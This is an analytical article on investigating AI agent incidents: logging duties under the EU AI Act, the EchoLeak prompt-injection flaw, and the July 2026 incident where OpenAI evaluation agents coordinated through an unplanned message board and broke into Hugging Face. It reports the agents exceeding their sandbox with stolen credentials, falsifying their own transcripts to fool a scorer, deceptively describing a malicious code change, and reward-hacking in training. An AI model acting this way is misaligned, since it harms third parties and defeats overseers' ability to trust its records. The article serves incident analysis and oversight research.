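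| Tools | Name, version, possible actions, access requirements | What the agent tried to do, what the tool returned, the tool's state before and after, errors |

The proposal explicitly includes the logs of every model in a system, such as one that checks another model's responses. The company would therefore keep the prompts and outputs of all four calls in the invoice run. Developers would also keep logs longer where mistakes are more likely or more costly, for instance when an agent helps with financial decisions or can make purchases. This would apply to the invoice agent. In serious cases, investigators might also get access to the harness code or the model itself to reconstruct the incident.

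Ezell and colleagues use EchoLeak, a 2025 vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, to show what happens without such records. Copilot is an assistant with access to users' emails, and researchers showed that hidden instructions in an email could make it reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the problem. Ezell and colleagues couldn't tell from the public information whether the model had mistaken the instructions for the user's, or had recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. To find out, they would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the outputs and the model's reasoning. Even then, they couldn't be sure if the reasoning didn't mention the email.

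The paper proposes a framework but doesn't test it on an incident with full logs. Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that the framework depends on voluntary cooperation, that no secure system exists for sharing sensitive incident data, and that uncertainty about liability can discourage companies from documenting incidents. The liability problem is hard to solve with better software, because a company that logs everything also creates evidence that could be used against it.

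### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires some logging, but only for systems it treats as high-risk. These are systems for the uses listed in its Annex III, such as screening job applicants, and AI in regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. An agent that reads CVs and rejects applicants would be high-risk, but an agent with the same design that pays suppliers' invoices probably wouldn't be.

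Three articles contain the main duties:

| Article | Who it binds | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The provider, who develops the system and puts it on the market | The system must technically allow the automatic recording of events over its lifetime |
| 19 | The provider | Keep these logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months |
| 26(6) | The deployer, who uses the system | The same |

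*Article 19*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, and *Article 26*, in the European Commission's online edition, both limit the duty to logs under the company's control and let other laws, particularly data-protection law, set a different period. When an agent calls other companies' models, whoever runs the harness controls the harness's log, but not the model vendor's copy or the trace of a sub-agent that runs on a third company's servers. A company that relied on a vendor's 30-day copy would fall five months short of the minimum.

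These duties don't apply yet. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. According to its preamble, the reason was that technical standards and the national bodies that check compliance were late. Systems already in use before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. For agents, the exemption will depend largely on whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change.

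#### Does each sub-model call need a record?

The Act doesn't mention sub-model calls, prompts or intermediate outputs. *Article 12*, in the European Commission's edition, requires the logs to cover events relevant to identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, to monitoring it after it goes on sale, and to monitoring its operation by the deployer. The only specific list is for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd, where the log must include the times of use, the reference database, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping*, a guide for developers, concludes that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record, and that providers should decide based on their risk assessment and the system's purpose.

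Read literally, Article 12 doesn't require a record of each call, but a provider would find it hard to justify leaving out the calls that feed a decision. Suppose the recruitment agent uses a helper model to summarise CVs, and the summaries drop foreign qualifications. A log containing only the CV and the rejection shows that something may be wrong, but nobody can use it to trace the problem to the summariser. If the log is supposed to help identify risks, the summary is a relevant event. This reasoning doesn't extend to a call that only drafts an email's subject line, so the duty is best read as depending on a call's effect on the decision. A default OpenTelemetry trace, which records times and token counts but no text, would probably not include enough detail about the calls that matter.

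*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that even recording inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions is not enough when people and AI systems share the work, because many serious failures come from unclear roles and poor oversight. On this view, the recruitment log should also show who could have overruled a rejection and whether they reviewed it. The Commission is responsible for issuing guidelines on applying Articles 12 and 26, which may settle how much detail is enough.

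None of the three logging duties mentions protection against alteration, so their wording would let a provider meet them with a text file that any employee can edit. The 2026 amendments give the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, the power to order companies under its supervision to retain data it needs. Such an order can stop a company from deleting logs during an investigation, but it can't recover logs already deleted.

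## The investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could attack computer systems. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each with a task from a benchmark called ExploitGym, and intended to isolate them from the internet and one another. Many of the tasks were impossible by the method the instructions allowed. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of the agents exchanged messages through a server meant for distributing software, and that about 700 of them joined in breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Roughly 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July, but OpenAI didn't find evidence until 20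 July that the attackers were its own agents.

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their account was one of three, each based on different records:

| | Hugging Face | OpenAI | METR and Redwood Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | About 17,600 actions from the agents' logs on one code sandbox | Its own systems, and the models' test and training runs | About 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries |
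| Period | 9 to 13 July | May to July | Mostly 7 to 13 July |
| Evidence on motive | Inferred from actions | Written reasoning | Written reasoning and messages |
| Access to training runs | No | Yes | No |

The agents were separate runs, not sub-agents of one root model, so no parent identifier connected them. They were connected mainly through a message board that OpenAI hadn't planned for. Tracing one agent's actions back would therefore end at a message from an unknown author, much as the trace of the invoice agent's April payment ended at a note from March.

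### What Hugging Face could see

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says the company used AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. The company first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. At that point, the company didn't know which model was behind the attack.

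Hugging Face published a longer, 23-page report in late July. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasts it with the little that OpenAI had published by then. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the report's passage on sources. Hugging Face counted only the actions it was "able to recover", sorted them into about 6,280 clusters, and described its view of the agents' motive as an inference.

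The two companies connected their cases by comparing records. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after its own discovery. OpenAI concluded only that the two incidents might be the same. That caution was sensible because some of the credentials the agents used had been exposed on the public internet, where another attacker could also have found them. The evidence for a link became much stronger when Hugging Face reported that its own investigation had found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server.

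### Matching messages to the agents that wrote them

OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues a 20 July copy of the message board. About 1.2 million of its entries began with the prefix that the agents used for messages. Most of these were fragments that could be reassembled into some 6,000 files, and the rest were about 63,000 separate messages. The investigators also received transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and full written reasoning. Many of the transcripts run to millions of tokens.

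A message such as "NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA" means little unless you know what its author was doing, and an agent's transcript doesn't show who wrote the messages it read. The investigators therefore had AI agents search the transcripts for the action that wrote a given message and the actions that read it. In a provenance graph, the message is an entity that one run generated and other runs used.

With these links, they could follow the break-in back to its apparent origin. On 9 July, the agent that had started the board posted about a dataset on Hugging Face that it couldn't open. Other agents began looking for credentials, and the next morning one of them found some that worked and shared them. Early on 11 July, the same agent found a way to get private data from Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds of others joined in.

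The evidence for one step in this chain is weaker than for the rest. Wijk and colleagues think a third agent passed on the request for credentials, because the agent that found the credentials wrote in its reasoning that it had to report to the third agent. They added this detail after leaving OpenAI's offices, when they could no longer check the transcript.

#### How much was missing

The first transcripts OpenAI provided, about 285 that it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, were a poor sample. To test them, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for their authors in the transcripts. Fifteen of the messages were about the attack, and the investigators matched only three of those to an author. OpenAI searched in more detail and matched six. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack and concluded that the transcripts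 held roughly 30% of the activity.

OpenAI invited the investigators back for a third visit and gave them 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. This time the set consisted of every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the board's address. The new material corrected some basic mistakes. The investigators had thought that "PHASEONE", a word that appeared throughout the board, was a stage in a joint project, but it was the name of an agent. They also learned only then that agents had succeeded in falsifying parts of their own transcripts.

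They repeated the test on the larger set with 100 new messages:

| Result | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the exact action that wrote the message | 93 |
| Found the agent, but not the action | 6 |
| Found neither | 1 |

In most of the six cases, the transcript stopped too early or had lost a stretch of activity when the agent's container (its isolated working environment) was reset. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their set wrote well over 95% of the messages, and that the transcripts contain a bit over 90% of the activity on the board. This is consistent with a separate estimate that resets erased 3% to 4% of the activity. The sample of 100 is small, so the 95% confidence intervals run from about 95% to nearly 100% for the share of messages and from 86% to 97% for the share of activity.

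Both figures are about one message board, but the agents also communicated elsewhere, including through files on outside services. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the messages that passed through the software server. The investigators found this estimate plausible but didn't check it carefully.

### Working out when things happened

The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for single actions, and OpenAI said that it couldn't reconstruct them in the time available. The investigators got round this by looking for moments when an agent happened to see the real time, for example in a web server's reply. If an agent saw the time *T*₀ and then, *n* steps later, *T*₁, they dated the *k*th step in between as

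*T*₀ + (*k*/*n*)(*T*₁ − *T*₀).

If the two times are 14:00 and 14:30 and there are 60 steps between them, the twentieth step gets 14:10. The formula assumes every step takes the same time, which is wrong when one tool call takes ten minutes.

The investigators measured the error by removing known times one by one and estimating each from its neighbours. Over about 139,000 such tests, the median error was 12 seconds, 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, and the worst was about nine hours off. These tests understate the error, because known times tend to come in clusters, where estimating is easy. OpenAI also supplied the exact times of 20 actions, and the estimates for these were within a few minutes. The estimated times are therefore reliable for ordering events on different days, but they can't show which of two agents acted first when they acted within minutes of each other.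 A message link is better evidence of order, because an agent can't read a message before another has written it.

### Transcripts that the agents had altered

The agents believed that the program scoring their tasks would read their transcripts for signs of cheating, so many looked for ways to falsify the record. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contain entries that don't match what happened. A hash chain wouldn't have helped, since the entries were already false when the log recorded them. The cases Wijk and colleagues found were small, easily recognised tests, and in one the agent's next thought was that the test had worked.

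The investigators found these cases with an AI classifier that missed at least some, so the true number is probably higher. They also can't rule out subtler alterations, because a good one would leave no sign in the transcript. They argue against large-scale alteration because a perfect forgery is much harder than a small test, and they saw no attempts in between. This argument is reasonable, and the agents' written reasoning supports it. The agents discussed their attempts openly, and the investigators found no sign that any had tried to disguise the reasoning itself.

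OpenAI reports that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. This is hard to reconcile with the 96 transcripts. OpenAI may be referring to a different copy of the logs, or only to attempts to rewrite earlier entries. Wijk and colleagues also never saw such a rewrite succeed.

### When the analysts are agents too

The investigators had six days to examine 1,300 transcripts. At ordinary reading speed, a person needs about 50 hours to read a million tokens, so reading that many from each transcript would take 65,000 hours, or more than 30 working years. The investigators therefore gave nearly all the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed large trees of sub-agents. OpenAI provided the API credits for free, and the work used about $400,000 of them, or some $300 per transcript.

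In a typical sweep, the model read every transcript in pieces and looked for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving humans. It listed relevant entries, explained each one and rated its importance from 1 to 5. Another agent then read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of others, and wrote a report. The agents produced well over a thousand pages, and the investigators read selected passages themselves. The investigators ran twelve sweeps over the full set of transcripts, but didn't have time to read and use much of the analysis from at least three.

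They caught several kinds of errors. One analyst left much of the data out of a figure, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. An early sweep for deception missed all the falsified entries.

The analysts also tended to side with the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and gave it a harmless-sounding description. The first analyst's summary didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analyst to review the summary, it replied that the first might have overstated how serious the behaviour was, since the other agents on the board had approved it. Wijk and colleagues therefore worry that the examples in their report are too charitable to the agents, or make them look more impressive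 and better coordinated than they were.

The analysts ran on a model that had taken part in the attack. The investigators never caught an analyst lying, but they aren't confident they would have. They think a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' mistakes, and they trust their conclusions less than they would for a simpler incident. Hugging Face used the same approach with a different model and doesn't report an error rate.

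The analysis was also a long run of sub-model calls, so anyone checking a figure in the report would need a trace of that run. The trace seems to have had gaps. The investigators no longer recall what some of their first searches were for, and they couldn't repeat some early experiments on the full data.

### What the agents were after

Hugging Face believed the whole intrusion was an attempt to steal the test's solutions. OpenAI's report also describes the agents as trying to steal them. Wijk and colleagues instead conclude that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the scorer worked so they could trick it.

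Some of the evidence doesn't depend on written reasoning. Within hours of the first message, agents on the board had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task, and one had confirmed that the method worked, so they had little need to steal answers after that. They held back from submitting these answers because they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the scorer to check how they had got each one. OpenAI hadn't set up any such check. The agents' false belief was recorded only in their messages and reasoning, so an investigator who knew only the real test and the agents' actions would have had no reason to suspect this motive.

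For the rest, they relied on reasoning. An AI analyst read the transcripts of the 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and listed every motive it found:

| Motive in the written reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Getting credentials or shared infrastructure | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
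| Carrying out another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Hugging Face's explanation fits these counts nearly as well as the investigators' does. The difference comes from a second question, in which the analyst picked one main motive per agent. The analyst chose the scorer for about 60 agents and solutions or other agents' records for about 30. Wijk and colleagues say that these two motives were often hard to tell apart, and that they had no time to check the classifications. An agent's written reasoning can also leave out motives that mattered. So the agents' interest in the scorer is well established, but it is less certain that this interest outranked their other motives.

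Investigators could have tested this with a replay in which they told an agent, just before it joined the attack, that the scorer checks only the answer. But OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the main model, and said its own researchers couldn't use it either.

The agents' written reasoning was more useful for finding things they considered but didn't do. A search for agents that thought of warning a human found between three and six, all of which dropped the idea. The investigators also concluded from the reasoning that agents often knew the attack was outside their task, though to save time the investigators based this on only 10 to 30 transcripts.

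Even with all these records, some basic facts remained unknown. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all the main coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues suspect that something outside the agents ended their runs, but they don't know what.

### How training produced the behaviour

The investigators' scope did not include why the models behaved this way. The only published evidence on that question comes from OpenAI, which used models to search the written reasoning from millions of earlier runs. In training runs that contributed to the main model, agents increasingly cheated and probed systems they weren't supposed to touch. Training sometimes rewarded this, which made the behaviour more likely to recur. One agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original found a way to copy it and got full credit.

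The agents' use of message boards also began in training. In May, an agent that lacked a file left a note asking other agents for it, and other agents found such notes and replied. OpenAI believes this grew out of training in which agents cooperated through an official tool. In the training run it examined, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

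This is a plausible explanation, but rates that rise during training don't show which part of the training raised them. Training again without the suspected part would test it. In experiments it calls preliminary, OpenAI switched the agents to the system prompt and harness that customers use, and found that the models' tendency to break into systems during ExploitGym tasks could fall more than a hundredfold. The experiments changed the prompt and the harness together, so they don't show which of the two mattered.

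It also reports that no model has ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks (22%), and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. This fits the investigators' finding that most agents began to look for ways to cheat when they were stuck.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI's 37-page report omits the prompt the company gave the agents and all of the real messages shown at a conference earlier that month. Wijk and colleagues summarise the prompt but don't reproduce it. Outsiders therefore can't check what the agents were told, which is the first thing an investigator would look up in an ordinary trace.

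### The dispute over access

In late July, METR set out what independent investigators of such an incident should be able to do. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists the main points, which can be compared with what METR got:

| METR's recommendation | Access at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run all the models involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
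| See complete transcripts | About 1,300, with a bit over 90% of the activity on the board |
| Interview staff | Nine researchers in some depth |
| Search the training data for similar behaviour | None |

OpenAI set the dates and agreed to seven questions, including one it had requested on whether the benchmark contributed to the behaviour. It could remove any non-public information from the report. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, down from over 100 in the private version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. It also removed some context about how the main model was trained. Wijk and colleagues state that nothing important to their conclusions is missing, except in the places they mark.

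Some readers objected that the terms of the investigation excluded the cause. The agents had begun leaving each other messages in May, but the agreed period started on 26 June, and the investigators saw only one transcript from before 6 July. These readers thought the investigators should have refused to take part or put much more emphasis on the gap. The complaint about emphasis is unfair, since the report's opening page says the earlier incidents were out of scope. The argument for refusing is stronger, because a report by outsiders can make a company look thoroughly examined when nobody outside has looked at its training.

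The investigators argue in their defence that they learned a lot they couldn't have learned otherwise, and that companies will stop inviting outsiders if doing so harms them too much. OpenAI let them in voluntarily, as Platformer notes. It also extended the visit from two days to six and provided more data when the first set was incomplete. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues admit that concern about discouraging other companies affected some of their decisions while they wrote and negotiated the text, though they stand by their conclusions. They deserve credit for admitting this, but a reader can't tell which passages were affected.

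Another weakness is that OpenAI supplied both the transcripts and the copy of the message board. The test with 100 messages only checks whether the two match, so it would miss an agent that was absent from both. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators saw no sign that they weren't. Hugging Face's records could serve as an independent check. Wijk and colleagues note one match, since the transcripts show the agents losing access on the day that Hugging Face says it cut them off. A fuller check would take a random sample of the 17,600 actions and look for the agent behind each one.
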